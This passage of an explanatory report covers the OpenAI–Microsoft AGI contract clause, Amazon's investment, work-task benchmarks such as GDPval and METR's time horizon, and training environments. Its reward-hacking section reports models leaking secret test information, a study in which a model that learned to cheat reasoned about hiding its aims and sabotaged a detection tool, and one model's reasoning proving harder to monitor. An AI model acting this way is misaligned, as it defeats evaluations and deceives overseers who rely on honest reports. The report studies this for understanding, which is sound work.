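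On either reading, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration, because it would keep its most valuable technology and could sell it to anyone. Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none at all. OpenAI held back because it depended on Microsoft for money and servers, and it could have lost both if a declaration looked opportunistic.

Microsoft supplied 85% of the capital that OpenAI's limited partners contributed, which gave it an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of corporate structure. GeekWire's examples of such decisions do not include declaring AGI, so invoking the clause may have been one of the few strong moves OpenAI could make without Microsoft's consent.

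### AGI as $100 billion in profit

OpenAI's for-profit arm capped how much its investors could earn. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues in July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining".

The 2023 agreement reportedly turned this limit into a definition of AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, that under the agreement AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion, according to Willison. Wired reported in 2025 that this concept was called "sufficient AGI" and that Microsoft had to approve any claim to have reached it.

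This is more a repayment condition than a theory of intelligence. It protects an investor from a board that announces AGI before the investor has earned its money back. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), or about seven times the roughly $13 billion it had invested. That target covers Microsoft alone and the $100 billion covers all the earliest investors, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Microsoft took seriously the possibility of one day collecting the upper limit.

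Profit is a flawed measure of ability. OpenAI could raise its profit by selling advertisements or cutting its research budget, without improving its models. A system that discovered a cheap cure for a common disease would add nothing to profit if OpenAI gave the cure away.

The words "ability to generate" are harder to apply because they require a forecast. Suppose a hypothetical lab's systems earn $5 billion in profit this year. Total profit would reach $100 billion after 20 years if annual profit stayed flat, but in the sixth year if it grew by 50% a year. The result therefore depends on which forecast is used and how far ahead it looks, and Microsoft, which had to approve the claim, had a strong incentive to prefer a cautious forecast.

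It isn't clear whether the profit test replaced the board's earlier power or was added to it. The Information's word "only" suggests that the test replaced that power. Wired described two separate tests, with the board still free to declare AGI in the Charter's sense on its own. GeekWire's account of the court records supports Wired's. According to GeekWire, a declaration by the board would have cut Microsoft off under the terms in force before October 2025. OpenAI's conduct in 2025 also makes more sense if the board had kept its power, because OpenAI was losing money and could hardly have threatened anyone with a profit test.

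### The unpublished "Five Levels" paper

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's approval. While the two were negotiating, Wired reported that OpenAI had written but not published a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". The title recalls the five-level scale that OpenAI had shown its staff in July 2024. Unnamed sources told Wired that the negotiations were a reason for holding the paper back, which OpenAI denied.

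OpenAI had a plausible motive for delaying the paper. If an official paper placed current models on a low level, Microsoft could cite it to dispute an early declaration of AGI. A paper that treated general ability as a matter of degree would also make it harder to say when AGI had arrived. But a scale with a clearly marked level for AGI might have helped OpenAI by giving the board a standard to point to. Whether publication would have hurt depends on what the paper contained, and companies also shelve papers for other reasons, such as doubts about quality. The press had reported the outline of the scale a year earlier, so withholding the paper would have kept back only the details and the company's formal endorsement. The claim that bargaining delayed publication is credible but unproved. Its sources are anonymous, and the company that denied it had an interest in doing so.

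Unnamed sources also told reporters that OpenAI had considered invoking the AGI clause over a coding agent, a system that writes and tests software by itself. This would have been hard to justify under the contract's definition, since programming is a small part of all economically valuable work. But a threat can give a company leverage even if it would probably fail in court. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Microsoft valued access to OpenAI's future models at $200 billion and saw a 10% chance that a declaration would stand. It should then have been willing to give up as much as $20 billion to remove the risk.

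On a podcast in February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking". He proposed that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. His point about self-assessment is reasonable, but the test also suited Microsoft, because growth of that kind would take years to show up in official statistics and no board could declare it.

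### From an expert panel to fixed dates

OpenAI could bargain with the AGI clause, and Microsoft could block OpenAI's change of structure. Microsoft also benefited from a deadline, because a financing round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing that change by the end of 2025. The companies signed a memorandum in September and closed the deal on 28 October.

Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) announced that day, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. GeekWire overstates the panel's power by summarizing the terms as having the panel make the declaration itself. The announced terms give neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to start the process, so OpenAI could delay a declaration indefinitely, though it could no longer make one binding by itself. The announcement does not specify who chooses the panel, what evidence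 the panel considers or which definition of AGI it applies.

Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase that the announcement leaves undefined. Verification would have ended three other things:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft;
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive position of its cloud service, Azure, as the place where outside developers connect their software to OpenAI's models;
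- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 anyway if no panel had verified AGI by then. This included models that OpenAI built only for internal use, but not such things as the architecture and weights of models, which Microsoft kept.

OpenAI therefore still gained from an early declaration, but much less than before. A declaration would now mainly have saved OpenAI money and let it sell more freely, whereas in 2019 it could have denied Microsoft the most important technology OpenAI would ever make.

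Microsoft had a small reason to welcome a declaration of AGI. The agreement let it pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to stay within limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as far above the scale of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The wording refers to a declaration, not to the panel's verification, so OpenAI's announcement alone would apparently have lifted the limits.

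Nobody can say how much OpenAI got for softening the clause, because the change was part of a much larger deal. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's purchases of computing power. OpenAI's value was also in dispute. Microsoft's bankers had put it at between $122 billion and $177 billion, and OpenAI's bankers had put it at $353 billion, while the final deal implied $500 billion.

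On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding from Amazon and others, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the terms between them had not changed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition, so the public could not tell whether it was the sentence from 2019, the profit test or something else. The statement also confirmed that Microsoft's revenue share covered money that OpenAI made through other cloud companies. A verified declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from sharing its later earnings through Amazon, so the date of AGI had, if anything, come to matter more to it financially.

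Two months later the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), which does not mention AGI, its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but up to a total cap. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud.

Willison and The Verge both inferred that the clause was dead. That left some uncertainty, because the April announcement also omits Microsoft's access to research methods, which had depended on the panel. Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger removes most of that uncertainty.

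If, for example, OpenAI had revenue of $40 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, the payments would be $8 billion a year. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have saved about that much if the panel had verified AGI a year sooner. Under the April terms, neither company gains financially from changing the date of verification. If Brockman had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" while the October terms were in force, lawyers at both companies would have had to work out whether he had declared AGI.

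### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and adding another $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". The wording makes it sound as if OpenAI would have to achieve something before it received the $35 billion.

Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator, which GeekWire covered in detail, describe a looser arrangement. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, and could be forced to buy them if OpenAI moved towards a public offering or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. After a Mandatory Funding Event, which Amazon redacted the definition of, it would have five business days to buy all the remaining shares. The commitment was to expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate commercial agreement between the companies ended.

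The hidden milestone remains unknown. The Verge and others speculated that it was AGI. GeekWire thought Altman had signalled otherwise by telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But that statement doesn't quite rule out AGI, because he was describing deals that end at AGI, as Microsoft's did, and the Amazon clause would have triggered a payment.

Amazon had paid the whole sum by the end of July 2026. According to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, Amazon's quarterly report of 31 July records $13.7 billion of the second part in the April–June quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after the quarter ended. These figures alone do not show whether OpenAI had met a condition.

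According to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times reported on 1 August that Amazon had paid in full although OpenAI had not met either of the two conditions, a public offering or a major technical breakthrough in AI.

The timing of the payments supports the Financial Times's account. A Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days, but Amazon bought some before the end of June and did not finish until the last week of July. Unless the companies had changed the terms, at least the first $13.7 billion must have been voluntary. This does not contradict Amazon's references to "conditions", because Amazon always had the right to pay before they were met.

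The April agreement with Microsoft seems to have released the money. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon committed the full amount only after that renegotiation, which cleared the way for Amazon to supply OpenAI's technology to its cloud customers. The newspaper had earlier reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal. If this account is right, the contract contained a capability milestone for five months, but a dispute between Microsoft and Amazon determined when OpenAI got paid.

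### Effects on bargaining and research

In both deals the milestone mattered most as something to negotiate over. The AGI clause gave OpenAI a threat against a partner with far more money, and Microsoft spent years reducing its exposure. It first got a profit threshold that needed its approval, then outside judges and rights that outlasted AGI, and finally fixed dates. As the sums grew, both companies preferred terms that an accountant could check. This history is better evidence of how AGI works as a legal trigger than of how it works as a goal.

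The clause also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about what it said about AGI. While the clause was in force, a paper that graded the company's models, or an executive's remark that AGI had arrived, could have become evidence in a dispute worth billions of dollars. That risk probably affected what OpenAI published, even if Wired's sources were wrong about the Five Levels paper. Outsiders should probably consider this incentive when they read the company's public statements about AGI from between 2019 and April 2026, and be somewhat less suspicious of later statements for this reason.

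There is very little evidence that the clause changed what OpenAI's researchers built. GeekWire's account of the court documents describes no research project that started or stopped because of it. This is weak evidence, since Musk's side chose the exhibits to support a case about the company's mission and might have had no use for a memo on research priorities. But the structure of the clause also suggests that it had little effect on research. It rewarded OpenAI for being able to declare AGI, and the easiest way to do that was to argue for a generous reading of the definition. A better model would have helped too, but OpenAI already had strong reasons to build one.

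The effect of a plain revenue target is easier to see. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wanted to see that figure before the next investment, which might be as large as $10 billion. Murati later testified that Altman had called the goal important for continued funding from Microsoft. OpenAI responded by expanding the team that brought its products to market and building its business with large companies.

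This is close to what research on goals in firms would predict. The target was specific, came from outside the company and carried a large reward, and staff could repeat it to one another. The AGI clause carried a larger reward but, at least until 2023, had no number for staff to work towards.

However, the documented response to the revenue target was in sales, and the target's effect on research is again hard to establish. ChatGPT came out in November of the same year, but Altman described it as a "research preview" of existing technology, and OpenAI might well have released it without the target. Microsoft's influence on the paid version is easier to see. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and told him "sooner is best". The paid version went on sale on 1 February at $20 a month, less than four years after OpenAI had chosen to license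 its technology so that it would not have to build a product.

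## How work tasks are measured and turned into training targets

To measure how well a model does "economically valuable work", somebody has to pick particular tasks, choose people to compare the model with and decide what counts as success. Three measures from 2025 differ in these choices. OpenAI's GDPval compares AI with professionals on tasks that professionals wrote. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that people had already completed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon", which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can handle. All three are task-automation metrics, which score how much of a defined set of work tasks an AI completes to an accepted standard. Labs can also train models on similar tasks, in which case the choice of tasks affects what the models become good at.

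### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it selects the mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. An occupation counts as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

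These choices settle several questions that OpenAI's Charter leaves open. Physical work is excluded, and "humans" means experienced professionals, with an average of 14 years in the job. Wages determine which occupations are included, but each occupation supplies five of the 220 tasks in the main graded set, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. A different weighting could change the result substantially, as the earlier example with office, physical and expert work showed.

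Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The professionals drew the tasks from their own jobs and took an average of seven hours to complete one. Other experts in the same occupation graded the 220 tasks by ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables, and each comparison took over an hour. The grading was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's work occasionally included its name. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

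Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round of GDPval, with experts rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The table of professional benchmarks it published with GPT-6 Astra in September does not include GDPval.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is built from whole projects. Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI, a company that sells training data to AI labs. They hired 358 freelancers through the platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The average project had taken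 a person 28.9 hours and cost about $630, though half of them cost $200 or less.

Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring rubrics for each project, but dropped them because a design could satisfy its rubric and still fall short of professional standards.

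In October 2025, the best AI agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects, or about six. This percentage, the automation rate, counts every project equally. The index also reports the dollar value of the completed projects and "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing all the projects. Suppose the index had two projects, for which people charge $200 and $1,000, and an AI could do only the first, for $5. The automation rate would be 50%, but the AI would have completed $200 of the $1,200 of work, or about 17%. The lowest cost of completing both projects would fall from $1,200 to $1,005, so autoflation would be about 16%. A lab would therefore look for cheap, easy projects if it wanted a high automation rate, but expensive ones if it wanted to lower costs.

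### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays specialists to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually work faster than people, so a model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in much less time.

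To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when p is one half. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β gives the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. Setting the left side to zero gives the 50% horizon, t = 2^(α/β).

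A model's time horizon depends on the success rate used to define it. For a hypothetical model with α = 1.2, β = 0.6 and t in hours, the 50% horizon is 2² = 4 hours. On a one-hour task, log₂(t) is zero, so the log-odds are 1.2 and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77%. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.386, and solving 1.386 = 1.2 − 0.6·log₂(t) gives an 80% horizon of about 0.81 hours, or 48 minutes.

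In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR pointed out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The formula gives the invented model a 98% horizon of under three minutes. Even for a real model, such a figure would be only illustrative, because METR doesn't have nearly enough tasks to measure reliability that high.

Models are also more uneven than the curve shows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer couldn't tell from a job's length which of these groups it would fall into.

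Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR then had too few long tasks to keep up with progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

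METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits The Information, reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

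The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise more steadily with length for longer tasks. A lab that chose a one-month horizon as a milestone would not know in advance how hard the final increases would be.

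### Why the scores disagree

In October 2025, the best AI systems matched or beat professionals on nearly half of the tasks in GDPval but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One deliverable | A whole freelance project | A self-contained technical task |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average | Up to about 30 hours |
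| Who or what grades | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Mostly a program |
| Early best result | 47.6% | 2.5% | About 110 minutes |

The difficulty of longer projects probably explains only part of the gap. If success fell with length as steeply as in the invented example, a system that scored 47.6% on seven-hour tasks would score about 21% on 28.9-hour tasks. The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval tasks tend to involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects include a lot of animation, audio, video and three-dimensional design. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's coffee-making horizon at about two minutes.

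Price does not predict difficulty well either. On a test built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's fee and a model's success rate, according to METR's January note. This is a problem for anyone who defines AGI by economic value, because models can improve at harder tasks without improving at more valuable ones, or the reverse.

Measured performance also depends on the grading method. Programs score METR's tasks by checking whether the result passes certain tests, but software can pass its tests and still be too badly organised for a colleague to take over. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the results as a whole.

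In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that this refutes METR's charts. It may not, because METR has always described its tasks as cleaner than real work, and the companies may define tasks and success differently. But anyone who used the benchmark figure to plan a workforce would greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete.

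### What the tests leave out

Most jobs depend on things nobody has written down, such as which client dislikes surprises or why a piece of old code looks strange. GDPval puts the full context in the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less of it. METR's human times come from people new to the task, so these times probably overestimate how long an insider would need. METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or an outside contractor.

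The tasks also lack interaction with other people. GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between individuals, Mazeika and colleagues dropped projects that needed human interaction, and METR said in its January note that it had no tasks with several rounds of exchange with a person. A model could do very well on all three without asking a client to clarify a vague instruction. METR wonders what a three-year horizon would mean, since people who work on something for three years get feedback from a manager along the way.

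Tasks with slow results are hard to include in a test because they can't be scored right away. The Remote Labor Index excludes search engine optimisation because evaluators would have to wait to see whether a website rose in the rankings. A GDPval grader can judge whether a sales plan looks convincing but doesn't find out whether it led to any sales. The tests also don't require anyone to deal with the consequences of a decision for a year and fix what goes wrong.

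The tests omit this kind of work because it is hard to score. That also makes it hard to use in reinforcement learning, so models may well be weakest at the work the tests omit. METR's November update partly supports this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so these abilities are improving too.

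### From test to training

A benchmark task and a training task have the same parts. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, a workspace such as a copy of an office program or a code repository, and a grader that turns the outcome into a score. METR observes in its January note that anything a program can grade can serve as an environment. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that METR's tasks were all automatically scorable, which is where reinforcement learning works best. METR concludes that to avoid overestimating real-world ability, it would have to build more realistic tasks than the labs use for training, even though the labs have far more money.

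Suppose an accountant writes a training task in which a model must reconcile a small firm's books, which contain three planted errors. The grading rules give two points for each error found, two for the right total and two for a clear memo to the client. If another model grades the attempts, training will probably make the first model better at finding errors. But the rules give no points for admitting doubt about a figure, so if the grader rates confident memos as clearer, training will reward confidence over thousands of attempts, even when the figures are doubtful.

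GDPval shows how much presentation can affect a model's score. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general instruction to check its work, including by rendering documents as images and inspecting them. This removed stray black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Clients would welcome the change, but it is weak evidence that the analysis in the documents was sound. The researchers also built an automatic grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. The grader is accurate enough to be useful as a cheap test, but training on its scores would be riskier, because the model could learn to produce work that the grader rates highly and experts don't.

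A lab could also train towards a particular benchmark. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had very few tasks in some length ranges and that several of these were cybersecurity contests. Training on such contests could therefore lengthen a model's measured horizon without making it much better at other work. The post gives no proof that any lab did this. Mazeika and colleagues guard against the same problem by keeping 230 of their 240 projects private, whereas OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for GDPval's 220 graded tasks.

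AI labs have disclosed little about what they do in practice. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model's skill at office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments" and says it trained the model to include only relevant context in its outputs. This is direct evidence that paid work is a training target at OpenAI, though the announcement doesn't connect the training with the Charter or GDPval. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tasks and grading rules for AI labs, said in October 2025 that it was paying these professionals more than $1.5 million a day.

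Press reports give more detail but rely largely on unnamed sources. TechCrunch (2025), in *Silicon Valley bets big on "environments" to train AI agents*, cited a report by The Information that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It also reported that the start-up Mechanize was offering software engineers salaries of $500,000 to build them. In autumn 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write instructions for training.

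Programming came first, because a lab can check code by running it. Finance, law and medicine came next, according to the reports about Mercor and OpenAI. These occupations pay well and produce a lot of text and numbers, much like the ones GDPval's selection rule favours. A lab pursuing a labour-centric milestone would choose roughly this order, but so would a lab that simply wanted to sell software to banks and law firms, and the reports give no evidence for one explanation over the other.

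### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that defeats the purpose of the task. METR met so much of it in June 2026 that it could not say how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three horizons:

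- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is its usual rule;
- 71 hours if it discards the attempts that involved cheating;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The longest is over twenty times the shortest, so the treatment of cheating affected the result more than several doublings of ability would. METR also notes that the wording of its instructions may affect how often models cheat, and that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication.

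In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tests can begin to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they took a model that had been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and showed it documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as making a program exit with a "success" signal before any test has run. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in environments from Claude's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

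The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, its scores also worsened on tests of other misbehaviour that it had not been trained to show. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to work on code for a tool that detects reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat, but much of the misbehaviour remained in tasks where it acted on its own.

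Models probably learn from human text that cheating goes with other kinds of bad conduct, so rewarding a model for cheating makes it more likely to misbehave in other ways too. The most surprising remedy based on this idea is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because permitted cheating no longer implied bad character. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did more varied safety training. Anthropic said it had begun to use inoculation prompting for Claude.

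The experiment made hacking easier than normal by teaching the tricks in advance and selecting weak environments. It shows that the spread can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does. Still, for labs that buy environments in bulk, that possibility makes a sloppy grading rule a safety problem, because the harm may appear in a quite different task from the one with the flaw.

Arguably, realistic work tasks also teach good habits. On GDPval, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to professionals most often because they failed to follow instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files they didn't deliver. To win more of these comparisons, a lab would have to train its models to read the request properly and finish the job. Doing what the user asked is a large part of alignment in everyday use, and it is also what paying customers want.

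OpenAI's own tests of Astra fit this reply. In a test with a difficult or impossible hacking task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. In an internal test, Astra made false claims about its own abilities 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Sol. But OpenAI also gave Astra specific alignment training, so the work tasks can't fully explain these differences and may not explain them at all.

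In June METR called Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour, and warned that a model that visibly misbehaved much less might have learned to evade detection. In tests with instructions to evade monitoring, Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over its reasoning on simpler tasks, and says Astra still struggles to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. Most of the improvement in behaviour is probably real, but a grader who sees only the finished work can't distinguish honest work from a well-hidden shortcut, and will reward both.

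### From better scores to more output

This kind of training has gone furthest in programming, so programming is the best place to check whether higher scores lead to more useful work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. However, the number of pull requests is itself a proxy for useful work, and developers could have partly met the order by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

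*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that measured both coding activity and software releases. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%.

We would expect a gap of about that size if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. Coding then takes about 14% of the original total, the other 60% is unchanged, and the team can put out roughly 35% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the number of releases by only two thirds. The rest of the time goes to things like reviewing, agreeing on what to build and dealing with users, most of which the benchmarks leave out.

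Downloads did not rise in line with the extra activity either. Slow reviewing can't explain that, since people can download whatever has been released. Some of the new software may be of little use to anyone. People may also need time to find new programs, in which case the figures will improve in a year or two.

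## Automating AI research as the goal

An AI that does the work of AI researchers produces better AI, which can then do more of the research. Most labour-centric milestones concern work whose results are used outside the lab. An AI that drafts contracts as well as a solicitor, for example, improves the next AI only through the money the contracts bring in. In October 2025 OpenAI set target dates for automating AI research, and in September 2026 it announced that it had met the first.

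### How the loop works and what slows it

The feedback loop has roughly five steps:

1. A lab trains a model and gives it to its researchers as an agent.
2. The agent writes code, runs experiments and watches over training runs, so the researchers can test more ideas.
3. Some of the ideas work. One might give the same ability for less computing power, for example.
4. The lab builds the successful ideas into its next large training run.
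5. The new model can take on more of the research than the old one did, and the loop starts again.

Automating AI research is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Anthropic uses the term only for AI that develops its successor entirely by itself, while others use it for any AI help that speeds up the research.

The loop doesn't have to accelerate. Better models make research faster, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each generation needs more research than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months, each new model makes research g times as fast, and each generation needs h times as much research as the one before. The generation that comes n turns later then takes

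12 × (h/g)ⁿ months.

With g = 1.5 and h = 1.2, successive generations take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. The infinite series sums to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so in theory an unlimited number of generations would arrive within five years. If h is 1.8 instead, they take 12, 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows despite AI's help.

The first case can't continue forever, because some steps don't get faster. If 3 of the 12 months go on a training run that AI cannot shorten, and the other 9 shrink by a fifth each generation, the generations take 12, 10.2 and 8.8 months, and never less than 3. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones treats the effect of AI on any field of research as depending on the strength of the field's bottlenecks, as well as on the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve,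 an agent that searches for better algorithms, had made one important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%.

Computing power is probably the most obvious bottleneck, since an agent can write an experiment in minutes but still needs chips to run it. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This suggests that the researchers already found computing power harder to spare than staff.

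Experiments also take time, and many of them have to happen in order. A thousand agents can test a thousand separate ideas at once, but they can't design an experiment that depends on a result they don't have yet. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of explosive progress usually include how fast technology adds research effort, but not how fast it improves our ability to use more effort in parallel. The paper still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, and differs from those forecasts mostly on when it will happen.

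Another factor is research judgement, the ability to tell which ideas deserve an experiment. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares an agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that nobody had noticed, and leaves the rest. A lab with such agents would see a burst of improvements and then sharply diminishing returns, until it built more capable agents.

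### The research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman set dates for OpenAI's plan to automate AI research. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported the goals as an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. OpenAI now dates the second goal to March 2028.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It did not specify how often the system must succeed at such tasks or how much help it can receive.

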